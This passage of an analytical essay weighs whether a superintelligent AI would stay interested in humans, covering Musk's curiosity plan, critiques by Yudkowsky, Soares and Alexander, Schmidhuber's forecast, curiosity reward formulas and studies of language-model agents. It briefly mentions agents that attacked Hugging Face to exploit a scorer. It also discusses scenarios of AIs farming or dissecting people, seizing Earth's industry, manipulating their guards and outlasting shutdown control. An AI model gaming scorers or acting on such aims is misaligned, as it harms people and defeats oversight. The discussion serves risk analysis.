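Leaving human society intact may also be an inefficient way to study it. Alexander suggests that an AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then simulate the rest. The simulated people might be as crude as the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everybody, vaporise the originals as unnecessary, run simulations until it had learned enough, and then take the Earth apart to build an enormous particle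 accelerator. He admits that this is "a bit overdramatic". In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that an AI that valued humans as historical relics could keep a digital record of how their atoms were arranged.

A defender of Musk could answer that a simulation contains only what its maker already knows or has measured. To find the simulation's errors, the AI would have to compare it with real people. Musk says something like this about engineering when he tells Patel that reality is the best verifier. Even a very good simulation would probably soon drift from real events, as weather forecasts do, because small errors grow.

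How much this helps depends on what the AI wants to know. An AI that wants to know what will happen to the humans who actually exist needs those humans. But if it wants to know how intelligent life works in general, it can also learn from a simulated history that departs from the real one, perhaps with far fewer resources. Musk describes an AI with the first kind of interest. An AI that set out to understand the universe could easily have the second, since scientists usually care more about general laws than about any particular specimen.

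### Better uses for the same matter

Musk mostly compares humans with rocks. He says Mars is boring because it has only rocks, and Earth is much more interesting. Patel replied that an AI wouldn't have to choose between humans and rocks, because it could turn humans into something more interesting than either.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already developed this objection in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They replace curiosity with a preference that sounds less appealing, so that readers aren't tempted to assume good results. Suppose an AI cares about symmetry. Humans have two matching sides and make very symmetrical car wheels, so someone could argue that the AI would want to keep humans around.

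But the atoms in a human body could form something far more symmetrical, and purpose-built factories could turn out symmetrical objects faster than human civilisation does. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI has a very odd idea of symmetry, by which humans are amazing specimens. The people alive today still wouldn't be the best possible specimens, so the AI could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer better ones. It would also have no reason to let them run around. It could keep more of them if each took fewer resources to store, so they would probably end up in farms.

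They compare these humans to chickens. People don't yet have a more efficient way to make eggs, so they keep hens, often in terrible conditions because those are the cheapest. People have also bred some meat chickens with breasts so large that the birds can't walk. The pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens, not from the desire for cheap eggs. People may also stop keeping some farm animals, as companies are now trying to make beef without cows.

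The same reasoning applies to curiosity. However an AI measured interest, happy and free humans almost certainly wouldn't score higher than everything else it could make. This seems right, but an AI might keep something that isn't the most interesting option if replacing it would gain very little. Musk relies on this when he tells Patel that an AI needs "scope" as well as "scale", and that a few more identical robots would be less interesting than humanity.

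An example shows what his argument requires. Suppose an AI controls a thousand planets, including Earth. Humans on Earth are worth 1 unit of interest to it. The first planet it fills with the most interesting artificial beings it can design is worth 10 units. It has already filled the other 999 planets with artificial beings of one kind or another.

| What the AI finds interesting | Interest from keeping humans on Earth | Interest from replacing them | Choice |
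|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy counts as much as the original | 1 | 10 | Replace |
| A copy of something it has already seen counts for very little | 1 | 0.1 | Keep |
| A copy counts for very little, but the AI can always design something new | 1 | 10 | Replace |

Musk means the middle row. Patel suggested the last row when he said that an AI could make a million varieties of robot, although he thought it might then leave humans on Earth and give the robots other star systems.

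People who discussed Musk's plan online in 2023 raised the same issue. One person replied that matter isn't scarce, since all of Jupiter is nearby, and that an AI would probably run short of creative ideas before it ran short of atoms. If so, it would eventually have spare planets and nothing new to put on them, and it would gain little by replacing humans. Human bodies aren't worth taking for their atoms either, since all the people alive weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass.

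People take up much more than their own bodies, though. They occupy land and use energy, both of which an AI that started on Earth could reach long before it could mine Jupiter. In the case from dependence, humans' control of nearly everything nearby is a reason for an AI to study them. For an AI that finds something else more interesting, that control could also be a reason to push them aside, at least until other supplies become as easy to get. The reply about Jupiter also included a warning that a curious AI might find billions of humans boring and decide that a few million were closer to the ideal number. And easy access to matter elsewhere would explain only why an AI needn't destroy humans, not why it should leave them free, so the farms remain a possibility.

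### Getting the intended kind of curiosity

All of this assumes that engineers could build an AI with roughly the curiosity Musk describes, which Alexander doubts. Developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the behaviour they reward. He imagines an AI that uncovers Mayan cities in the jungles of Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It passes every test of curiosity, but it has actually learned to want to know the position of every atom in the Solar System. Once it is powerful enough, it might destroy the Solar System, because it can be certain of every fact about an empty one.

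He gives other examples. An AI curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because new people would make the world harder to know. If an AI measured interest by mathematical complexity, it might replace humans with random noise, which is more complex by some definitions. In each case the AI could behave well throughout training, and its developers wouldn't discover the mistake until the AI had the power to act on it.

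Yudkowsky and Soares think this problem has already appeared on a small scale. In July 2025, Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. They explain in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. They take the episode as evidence that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. It's fairly good evidence that an instruction to be frank and accurate can go badly wrong, but weaker evidence about curiosity, which xAI wasn't testing. The instruction was also part of the text that Grok received before each user's message, and changing that text is a much shallower intervention than training. But Musk complained that changing it hadn't worked and that the trouble was in the underlying model.

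Musk answers that engineers need better tools for looking inside an AI. He told Patel that xAI was working on "debuggers" that could trace a mistake to its origin, down to individual artificial neurons if necessary, and show whether the AI had tried to deceive anyone. Such tools would help any company, whatever goal it chose for its AI. Alexander likewise says that instilling the right goal is no worse a problem for xAI than for anyone else, but he thinks parts of Musk's strategy would make it harder to solve in practice. He also speculates that an AI might accidentally learn a goal close to, but not quite, the right kind of curiosity, and that such goals are unusually bad and could end in vivisection.

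He would rather have an AI that follows orders. Companies can put obedient AIs to work in offices now and learn from their failures, while a maximally curious one has less obvious commercial use. If Musk had an obedient superintelligence, he could tell it to try being maximally curious, and if it started vivisecting people he could tell it to stop. An AI that was curious from the start might have no reason to obey.

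Musk would point out that someone has to give an obedient AI its orders, and that person's morality may be no better than anyone else's. But choosing curiosity doesn't avoid that problem. A curious child may love dinosaurs and find history dull, while her brother prefers history. Whoever trains an AI to be curious has to decide, or leave to chance, which of the countless things it could learn about will interest it, and whether people are among them.

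## The case for indifference: other AIs and resources beyond Earth

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity since about 1990, expects AIs to be interested in people, but only for a while. He thinks AIs will study humans until they understand them, then become interested in one another instead, and eventually leave for space, where nearly all the energy and matter are. If he is right, human control of the Earth's resources would matter to AIs only at first.

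### Schmidhuber's forecast

He describes all three stages in an interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He says AIs will be "super interested" in humans and in their own origins as long as they don't understand life and civilisation. In the long run, he expects them to be much more interested in other AIs. He also expects them to expand to wherever there are resources. Since space has a billion times more sunlight than the Earth, he says, they will emigrate and have very little to do with humans.

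On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Juergen Schmidhuber says he expects AIs to lose their fascination with life once they understand it, as people do with other things. Other AIs would then be their most interesting sources of information. Alexander also expects a curious AI to get bored with humans, but he fears that it would replace them with something more interesting. Schmidhuber is less worried because he expects bored AIs to go elsewhere.

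Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would become fascinated with humans in the first place. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, they consider an AI that wants only to find simple explanations for what it observes, a goal Schmidhuber has recommended. It could build devices that turn a short "seed" number into complicated output and then reveal the seed. Each device would supply a puzzle with a simple answer, and the AI could solve far more of these every second than human art and science could ever provide. This is a good reason to doubt that such an AI would find humans fascinating. But it would still need electricity for its devices, so it might have to deal with the people who supplied it.

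At a conference in 2016, in remarks that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Schmidhuber predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, and said that AI would colonise the galaxy within a few million years after that. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a faster version, in which AIs travel by radio at the speed of light and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. Software can travel by radio only to a place that already has a receiver, so something physical has to get there first. The 2050 prediction matters most here because most people alive today could expect to see that date.

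He still held most of these views years later. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Schmidhuber says that AIs which set their own goals will solve many problems that interest humans before they go where most of the physical resources are. He says future AI scientists will be very interested in how they emerged from human civilisation, but only specialists, the "AI historians", will want to know the details. According to the summary of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), a podcast interview recorded earlier, he expects fascination with their origins to motivate AIs to protect life, though other AIs and space will interest them more. Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT, Jürgen Schmidhuber is already talking* (2026) describes a lecture he gave that May about self-replicating machines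 and the future of the universe, but doesn't mention any period in which AIs are fascinated by people.

So he predicts that most AIs, but not all, will lose interest in humans. The historians are an exception, although they might be content with old records, as most human historians have to be.

### Competitors and collaborators

Schmidhuber also expects AIs to turn to one another because they are similar. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that most beings are mostly interested in those similar to themselves, because they can work with or compete against them. Politicians are interested in other politicians, frogs in other frogs, and superintelligent AIs will be interested in other superintelligent AIs. He told The Hindu that the same principle shows whom to fear. In his view, someone who shares your goals is a threat when the two of you have to fight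 over them, which is why a man's worst enemy and his best friend are both human.

Humans and ants have little to compete over or work on together. Schmidhuber says that people aren't very interested in ants, and that being smarter than ants hasn't led people to kill them all. He also says that the world's ants weigh about as much as its humans. His argument doesn't depend on this, because even if ants weigh far less, they greatly outnumber humans and nobody has set out to exterminate them. He concedes that humans have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew existed, so indifference doesn't guarantee safety.

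The software entrepreneur Zeljko Svedic argues that conflict requires scarce resources. The owners of two factories that use water from the same river may never think about each other until a dry summer. Similarly, AIs with almost unlimited energy in space would have little reason to fight humans over the Earth. However, scarcity depends on what someone can get at the time. A large lake a thousand kilometres away won't help the factory owners this summer unless somebody has already built a canal.

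Schmidhuber's principle also poses a problem for his forecast. Similar beings usually want the same things, as two frogs or two politicians do, but very different beings can too. A wheat farmer is nothing like a locust, yet he would be far more interested in a swarm heading for his field than in most other wheat farmers, because the locusts want his wheat. A new AI would be very unlike the people around it, but it would want electricity and computers, which they also want and already hold. If interest follows competition and collaboration, the AI would at first be interested in humans, because they would be its first competitors and collaborators.

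Ants aren't in that position, because they hold almost nothing that humans must ask for, although Katja Grace, who also writes about AI, points out that they could do useful jobs for us if we could talk to them. Nobody needs a colony's permission to build a house, and ants can't decide to cut off the electricity. When ants get into something people want, such as the sugar in a kitchen, people quickly become interested in them, usually in order to kill them. Humans would be like ants to an AI only if it needed nothing from them and they weren't in its way.

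Other AIs would also be run by people, at least at first. To predict what a rival would do next, an AI would have to understand the staff who decide what the rival works on and can switch it off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit Schmidhuber's principle quite well, because they worked together on a shared goal, but that goal was to understand a scorer that people had written.

### How little of the Sun reaches the Earth

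By the time sunlight reaches the Earth, it has spread out over a sphere with a radius of about 149.6 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc with a radius of only 6,371 kilometres. Its share of the Sun's light is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

π × 6,371² / (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 1 / 2,200,000,000

Schmidhuber's "billion times more sunlight" is therefore a little low, if anything. If an AI could collect all the Sun's light, humans would control less than a billionth of the energy available to it, even if they kept all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

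Humans' share of the resources in use would become small long before AIs captured all of the Sun's light. Suppose AIs built enough solar collectors in space to catch as much light as the Earth does, and then kept doubling the number. After ten doublings, the Earth would receive only about a thousandth as much light as the collectors. Nobody knows how fast such an industry could grow. Using the whole Sun would take about 31 doublings, or 31 years if the number doubled every year and about three centuries if it doubled every ten.

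The imbalance between the Earth and the rest of the solar system is smaller for matter. Jupiter has 318 times the Earth's mass, but most of that is hydrogen and helium. The Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets and roughly 2,500 times the mass of the asteroid belt, so an AI that wanted a great deal of rock and metal might not consider the Earth negligible. However, nearly all of the Earth's matter lies much deeper than any mine. Lifting a tonne of iron off the Earth also takes far more energy than lifting it off an asteroid, which favours asteroids as a source of material for building in space.

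Humans could get a lot of attention from AIs even though Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's energy. Suppose the amount of thinking AIs could do was proportional to the energy they used. If AIs that used the Sun's entire output spent one part in 2.2 billion of their thinking on humans, that would be as much thinking as an AI could do if it ran on all the sunlight reaching Earth and thought only about humans. Schmidhuber's AI historians might be a very small minority of AIs and still know more about humans than we know about ourselves.

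### Leaving needs things that humans own

These resources are no use to an AI that can't reach them, and at present people own the means of getting there. In his 2026 lecture, Schmidhuber said that AI dominated the digital world but had "not yet conquered the physical one", according to Media Marketing. In 2024 he gave the example of an electrician, since no robot could come to your house and fix the wiring. A factory that copies itself would face the same difficulty at the start, because something else would have to build the first one and put it into space.

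Musk expects AI to take over mental work first and humanoid robots to take over physical work next, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Najodważniejsza prognoza Muska*, a Polish account of his July 2026 interview with The Economist. SpaceX, his rocket company, would then supply the energy and space infrastructure for a civilisation run by superintelligence. He expects most of his predictions to come true within five to ten years. Even on that fast schedule, an AI would need rockets from a company owned by human shareholders.

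The AI still wouldn't necessarily have to study the shareholders closely, since a price list might be enough, as it might be for electricity. It would have even less to find out if its makers already planned to put it into space. It would have more reason to study officials who could refuse to license a launch.

AIs that could operate in space could also stay on the Earth. The word "emigrate" suggests leaving one place for another, but software can copy itself to the asteroid belt and keep running in Berlin. Some AIs would probably have work to do on the Earth for as long as it had factories and power stations they could use, even if others were working near Jupiter.

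How much the Earth would be worth to them depends on when they could use it. Suppose an AI wants to collect as much energy as possible over a very long time:

- If it already has collectors all around the Sun, leaving the Earth its sunlight for a whole year costs it as much as wasting the Sun's output for 14 milliseconds.
- If it hasn't built them yet, and taking over the Earth would let it finish one day sooner, that day brings as much energy as six million years of the Earth's sunlight.

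An AI like this could ignore the Earth once its collectors were finished, but while building them it would have strong reason to use anything on Earth that helped it finish sooner. An AI that wanted much less energy wouldn't be in such a hurry, though it also might not go into space at all.

Schmidhuber's own view of competition makes it harder to believe that AIs would all leave the Earth alone. In an older email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said that once somebody published a workable recipe for self-improving AI, people would build AIs with many different goals, often partly in conflict with those of humans. He expected the laws of physics and the available resources to determine which of them multiplied and became dominant. If he is right, AIs that used the Earth's factories as well as the asteroids might outgrow those that used only the asteroids. The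 advantage would shrink as industry in space grew, but an early lead could be hard for the others to make up. A few such AIs would be enough to bring humans and AIs into competition on Earth.

### The order of events

The case from dependence and the case for indifference are both compatible with AIs being very interested in humans early on and much less interested later. They differ mainly over how long the early period would last and whether AIs would still want anything on Earth after it ended.

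| Order of events | How interested AIs would be in humans |
|---|---|
| AIs need human industry for a long time, on the Earth and in space | Strongly, at least in the people who run it |
| AIs expand into space while humans still own the industry on Earth | Strongly, until the industry in space can maintain itself |
| AIs take over industry on Earth before expanding into space | Less and less, even before they leave, except where people are in the way |

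The table covers only instrumental interest, so an AI that was curious about people might stay interested in every row.

AIs would become indifferent to humans soon only if they wanted little that humans occupy and, not long after becoming powerful, got machines that can mine, build and repair themselves without people. They would depend on humans for long only if powerful AIs arrived well before such machines. If that gap were six months, AIs would be intensely interested in humans only for that time, but if it were fifty years, whole generations of people would live among AIs that needed them.

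Schmidhuber also assumes that humans can't follow AIs into space. But humans could keep some control there without going in person. A company that launched a factory to the asteroid belt could own whatever the factory built and keep a way to shut it down, so an AI in the factory would still have reason to think about people on Earth. Distance would weaken their control, though. A radio signal takes about 10 to 35 minutes to reach the belt, so someone who sent a shutdown command might wait more than an hour to find out whether it had worked.

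## What a curiosity objective rewards, and what AI systems attend to

Musk and Schmidhuber disagree about how long an AI would find humans interesting, but both assume it would value learning for its own sake. A powerful AI might not have that goal. If it did, its interest in humans would depend on how that goal defined learning, and the definitions engineers have tried lead to very different behaviour.

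### Would an advanced AI value learning for its own sake?

There is a reasonable argument that a powerful AI would be interested in humans. An agent that never investigated anything would miss facts it needed, and nobody can predict which facts those will be. Evolution probably gave animals curiosity for this reason. An AI without curiosity would do badly, so a smart one would notice the problem and make itself curious.

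In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent that doesn't love discovery can still investigate something because it expects the answer to be useful. It can estimate how useful the answer would be by calculating the value of information, as the AI that wanted telescope time did.

Some useful facts are hard to foresee, though. Somebody who notices an odd patch of soil might dig there out of curiosity and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares think a calculating agent could find it too. Evolution has given people a rough sense of what is worth a look, so a squawk from the bathroom makes them very curious and discoloured soil makes them slightly curious. An agent with no such feelings could study past discoveries, notice that some information proves useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and set aside some effort to look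 for more. It might investigate every squawk but dig up discoloured soil only when digging took little effort. It might also choose better than people do, since students often find the mathematics of lightning boring even though it is much more useful than stories about Thor.

An agent like this would have no reason to give itself a love of discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares compare doing so to a chess grandmaster trying to become sentimental about her pawns. She already protects them when that helps her win, and affection would lead her to protect them even when it didn't help.

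They give a similar example about novelty. An AI that wanted the tastiest possible cheesecake might use up a whole galaxy over a million years trying every plausible recipe, but once it expected to find nothing better, it would make the best one forever. An AI that took the same approach to humans would study them only as long as that helped it achieve some other goal.

Humans did come to value knowledge for its own sake, however. Natural selection presumably favoured ancestors who looked into things because they left more descendants, but people now enjoy finding things out even when it has nothing to do with survival. Training could have the same effect on an AI. Developers reward it for solving problems, and investigating the unexpected helps with so many problems that it might become a goal in itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed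 into their terminal goals, as humans did. An AI rewarded for exploring early in training might, they say, develop its own instincts about what to investigate, but they don't expect those instincts to look much like human curiosity.

They also say that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might later replace it with the more efficient calculation. By their own reasoning, though, an AI would have a motive to keep the drive. In another of their examples, an AI that wants only titanium cubes refuses to make itself seek happiness instead, because there would then be fewer cubes. An AI that valued learning for its own sake could likewise refuse to give up that goal, because it would then learn less. It would be more likely to drop a habit of exploring if it regarded exploring only as a means to other goals.

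Intelligence alone probably doesn't make an AI value learning for its own sake. But some training methods might produce this value by accident, and engineers can also reward curiosity on purpose.

### Four ways to reward curiosity

Engineers have to turn curiosity into a number before they can reward it. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) compares several formulas for doing so. Each applies to a system that uses a model of the world to predict what it will observe next.

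The simplest formula rewards prediction error:

Reward = −log p(what the system observes next)

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. With a base-2 logarithm, the reward is in bits. An event to which the model assigned probability 1 gives no reward, the result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit, and an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance gives about 10 bits. Because less probable events give more reward, the system seeks out whatever it predicts worst.

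A second formula rewards learning progress:

Reward = error of the old model − error of the new model

The system tests both models on the same observations, so the reward measures how much its predictions have improved, whether they were good or bad to begin with. Schmidhuber's version, compression progress, measures error by the number of bits the system needs to store everything it has observed. It rewards the system for finding a shorter description, so a discovery like Kepler's would earn a large reward.

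The third formula rewards information gain, which is how far a new observation changes the system's beliefs about how the world works:

Information gain = Σ p(h after) × log [p(h after) / p(h before)]

Each h is a hypothesis about the world, the two probabilities are the system's confidence in it before and after the observation, and Σ means summing over all the hypotheses. The system can't know what it will observe until it acts, so it averages over the possible observations and chooses the action with the highest expected gain. The knowledge-seeking agents Laurent Orseau has studied have this aim, but they are mathematical ideals, not working programs. According to Kim and colleagues, existing methods of estimating information gain are impractical for modern neural networks, so engineers use substitutes such as learning progress.

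Two coins show how these objectives differ. The system knows that the first coin is fair. Every toss earns 1 bit of prediction error, but the system never learns anything, so its learning progress and information gain are both zero. The second coin has either two heads or two tails, and the system thinks each is equally likely. Its first toss earns 1 bit under all three formulas, because the result is surprising, reveals which kind of coin it is, and makes the next prediction perfect. Later tosses earn nothing.

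Learning progress differs from expected information gain mainly in timing. A system can work out before the first toss that the second coin is worth tossing, but it makes progress only once it has tossed the coin. Kim and colleagues warn that a system may give up on something hard but learnable if it measures its progress over too short a period.

Empowerment, the fourth objective, is the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry to its future observations:

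Empowerment = max I(A; O)

A stands for the agent's next few actions and O for what it observes after them. I is their mutual information, the number of bits of information the observations provide about which actions the agent took. "Max" means the agent chooses among its actions in whatever way makes this number largest. If every action has a certain and recognisable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. In a room with four unlocked doors to four different places, empowerment is 2 bits.

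Researchers often group empowerment with the other three because it also needs no outside task, but it rewards having options rather than learning. Empowerment resembles power as Turner and colleagues define it, except that it doesn't depend on how good the options are.

### Where control of resources enters

None of the first three formulas contains a term for who controls anything. Suppose two people have equally complicated habits, but one is choosing her lunch and the other is deciding how much water to release from a dam. If a system can watch both of them all day, they are equally interesting to it. But if it sees only readings from gauges along the river, its data will show the effects of the dam operator's habits every day and nothing about the lunches. It may have to model the operator to explain why the river rises at six in the morning. Her control makes her more interesting only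 because it spreads the effects of her decisions to places the system observes.

People can also give or refuse access to things worth observing, as the astronomers on the telescope committee could, so a curious AI might have an instrumental interest in them even if watching them taught it nothing interesting. A system rewarded only for prediction error is an exception, because it needs little from people beyond the electricity to keep running and reading a random number generator, whose output it can never learn to predict.

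Human control directly affects an agent's empowerment. Suppose a guard stands outside the room with four doors. If he locks two of them, the agent's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. It falls to zero if he locks three and forces the agent through the fourth, or if he pushes the agent through a random door whatever it does. If he leaves all four unlocked and will open four more on request, it rises to 3 bits.

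An imprisoned agent that maximised empowerment would have to pay attention to its guard, however dull he was, because he could narrow or widen its options. It would not have that reason to pay attention to a fascinating prisoner in the next cell. It would gain most from a guard who reliably did what it asked, because it could then act through him. An AI with this objective comes closest to being interested in humans because they control resources, but it would be interested in influencing them, and it would be better off controlling the resources itself.

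### A rock, a source of noise and a town

A simple example shows how two of these objectives would direct an AI's attention. An AI spends five rounds observing a rock, a source of random noise and a town. The numbers are its average prediction errors, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than guessing.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock: prediction error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
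| Noise: prediction error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Town: prediction error | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Town: improvement since the last round | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |

An AI rewarded for prediction error would prefer the noise in every round. Over the five rounds, the noise would give it a total reward of 5.0, compared with 2.6 for the town. An AI rewarded for learning progress would get no reward from the rock, which it already predicts perfectly, or from the noise, which it can't learn to predict. It would prefer the town until round 5, when it would have no reason to prefer any of the three.

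In round 5, the AI still gets a lot wrong about the town, but it loses interest because its predictions have stopped improving. This can happen long before it understands everything. Its interest could return if the town changed, for example by building a railway, or if the AI acquired a better model and could use it to find patterns in the remaining error of 0.35.

The numbers depend on the learner as well as the town. A very weak AI might never get its error below 0.9, so the town would seem little different from noise. A very strong one might reach 0.35 almost immediately, collect all its reward at once and move on. A learner would therefore attend to humans longest if it found them difficult but not impossible to predict. A superintelligence might find them far too easy to predict to hold its attention for long. Under this objective, Musk's hope that an AI would keep watching humanity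 makes sense only if people keep producing things that are new to it and that it can learn to predict.

Whether the AI keeps watching the town also depends on what else it could watch. In round 4, it improves by 0.05 by watching the town. If it could improve by 0.2 by watching a coral reef, it would switch to the reef before it had finished learning about the town.

Control of resources affects these numbers only if it changes how people behave or what the AI can see. If the residents sold their power station to the AI but went on living exactly as before, the town's rows would stay the same.

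### Simulated agents that preferred to watch animate shapes

Kim and colleagues tested objectives like these in a simulated room. A curious agent stood in the middle and could only turn or stay still. Each quarter of the room held a different kind of behaviour, and the agent could see only one quarter at a time, so it had to choose what to watch.

Plain spheres carried out the behaviours, with no faces or other features to show which were meant to be animate. Some imitated inanimate things by staying still, moving back and forth, or wandering at random. Others imitated animals or people by going from object to object, chasing each other, copying each other's movements, or playing peekaboo, in which a sphere hid when the agent stared at it and came out when the agent looked away. Each of these four animate behaviours had a regular and a less predictable version.

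The researchers ran each of the eight in two kinds of room. In the mixed room, one sphere showed an animate behaviour, one stayed still, one moved back and forth, and one moved at random. In the noisy room, one sphere showed an animate behaviour and three moved at random. They scored each agent by how accurately it had learned to predict the spheres, relative to an agent that turned at random, which scored 1 by definition.

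| Reward | Score in the mixed room | Score in the noisy room | Indifferent to animate spheres | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress, compared with a slow average of past models | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Learning progress, compared with the model one step earlier | 2.20 | 2.46 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Novelty | 1.25 | 0.85 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
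| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The agents in the top row watched the animate spheres much more than the other agents did, although nobody had told them animate things were special. Kim and colleagues call an agent indifferent if it divided its attention between animate and inanimate spheres much as an agent that turned at random did. Agents rewarded for prediction error fixated on noise every time and learned less than the random agent.

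The agents in the second row also had a reward for learning progress, but their old and new models were usually too similar for the difference between them to be a useful signal. A curiosity objective that is sensible on paper can still produce indifference if engineers measure it badly.

The best agents typically turned to the animate spheres early on, then lost interest as their predictions became accurate, much as the AI loses interest in the town. The spheres followed fixed programs, so the agents eventually had little left to learn about them. People don't follow fixed programs, but nobody knows how much a superintelligence would have left to learn about them.

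These results support part of the case from curiosity, since some learning objectives draw attention to things that behave like living creatures. But the room was very simple, and the researchers gave the agents the spheres' positions and told them which spheres affected one another. The top scores also varied a lot between behaviours. No sphere controlled anything the agents needed, so the experiment can't show what happens when the most interesting thing in the room isn't the most powerful one.

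### Language-model agents without a task

Most of today's best-known AI systems don't learn mainly from curiosity objectives. Developers train language models to predict text and then reward them for following instructions and completing tasks. Researchers can still look at what these systems do when nobody gives them a task.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tried this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. He ran each model three times for ten cycles, and the last message of each cycle served as a private note for the next. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who mostly only replied. Their instructions said that they had no external task and could do what they wanted.

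The 18 runs fell into three patterns:

- In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One read up on how ants find routes, invented an algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark bad paths, and then looked for mistakes in its own code.
- In four runs, the agent ran experiments, often on itself. One tried to predict the first thing it would do in its next cycle and got it wrong.
- In seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature. One asked whether it was still the same agent from cycle to cycle, in the manner of the old puzzle about a ship whose owners replace every plank.

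None of these patterns has humans as its main subject. The agents did talk to the operator, with Claude Sonnet 4 sending about eight messages per run and OpenAI's o3 fewer than one. When one agent asked what it would mean to win the game they were playing, the operator replied that the game couldn't go on forever because he was mortal, and the agent incorporated this answer into its philosophy.

The operator also had complete control over the agents' existence, and they were told in their instructions that he had started and hosted the system. No agent asked him for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is at most weak evidence against the case from dependence, because an agent with no goal has little to gain from the person in charge. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the one that researched a software project's maintainers, had tasks to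 complete.

The instructions may also have encouraged the agents to act curious, since they described each one as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The differences between models suggest that training mattered a great deal. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of its. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for these patterns.

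### What agents discuss on Moltbook

Far more evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts and comments, and humans are only supposed to watch. Three studies from its first weeks differ widely on how much the agents write about humans.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) counted keywords in messages from Moltbook's first three and a half days. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted 106,136 English posts into six themes based on the posts' titles. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 361,605 posts over 23 days and classified the topics of the substantive English posts as concerning AI, humans, the relationship between the two, or something else.

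| Study | What it counted | About AIs themselves | About humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | Messages with a relevant keyword, without duplicates | 68.1% | 37.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Posts in the closest theme | 30.9% | 5.4% |
| Dube and colleagues | Posts, by topic | 21.3% | 15.8% |

Differences in method explain much of the disagreement. Holtz's keywords for identity include common words such as "think" and "feel", and his keywords for relations with humans include "friend" and "partner", which could refer to other agents. Li and colleagues had only one theme about humans, which was helping them, so an agent that wrote about human history had to be placed under a different theme. The last figure in the table adds together posts about humans and posts about their relationship with AI.

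All three studies nevertheless found that the agents wrote more about themselves than about humans. In the study by Dube and colleagues, AIs were the subject of 10.4% of topics but 21.3% of posts, so agents returned to those topics unusually often. Humans or their relationship with AI were the subject of 16.7% of topics and 15.8% of posts. These figures give limited support to Schmidhuber's expectation that AIs will become more interested in each other than in people, because much of the writing is about the agent's own memory and identity rather than about other agents. Holtz also found that 93.5% of comments received no reply, which suggests that the agents paid little attention to each other's writing.

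Some posts do mention dependence on humans. Li and colleagues quote an agent that said it wanted to be the first to pay its own server bills, which they read as a response to relying on human-paid subscriptions. About 18% of the posts they studied concerned cryptocurrency and other markets. In another post, an agent tried to raise money to find its human a girlfriend, which suggests something more like concern, or at least an imitation of it.

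The agents' general remarks about humans are less friendly. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) searched more than a million posts for sweeping claims about humans. They left out sentences that mentioned only "people", because agents on Moltbook often use that word for one another. Of the 5,248 claims that judged humans' morality, friendliness, competence or autonomy, 68.5% were about competence. More than three-quarters of those were negative, typically describing humans as slow or unreliable.

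Xu and colleagues think the agents often judge humans as users or decision-makers whose limitations affect the agents' work. That would fit the argument that AI would be interested in humans because it depends on them, since an agent that waits for someone's approval has a reason to care whether that person is competent. But fewer than 1.5% of the posts contained even a candidate for such a claim, and the researchers used a language model to decide which candidates counted.

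Agents also differ in how they explain their own writing. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), agents had to describe their posts. One said that it reflected on what it means to be an agent in a relationship with a human, and another said that it wrote about the gap between reasoning and physical effect. These answers are weak evidence of what holds an agent's attention, because a language model's explanation of its own behaviour may be just another plausible piece of writing.

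### Why human text makes the evidence hard to interpret

These agents learned to write from human text, which is full of people, so they would know a lot about humans even if humans controlled nothing. The text also includes many stories about machines that wonder whether they are conscious, and an agent that wonders the same thing may only be continuing such a story. A model's interest in humans, or in itself, could therefore come from its training text and have nothing to do with who controls resources.

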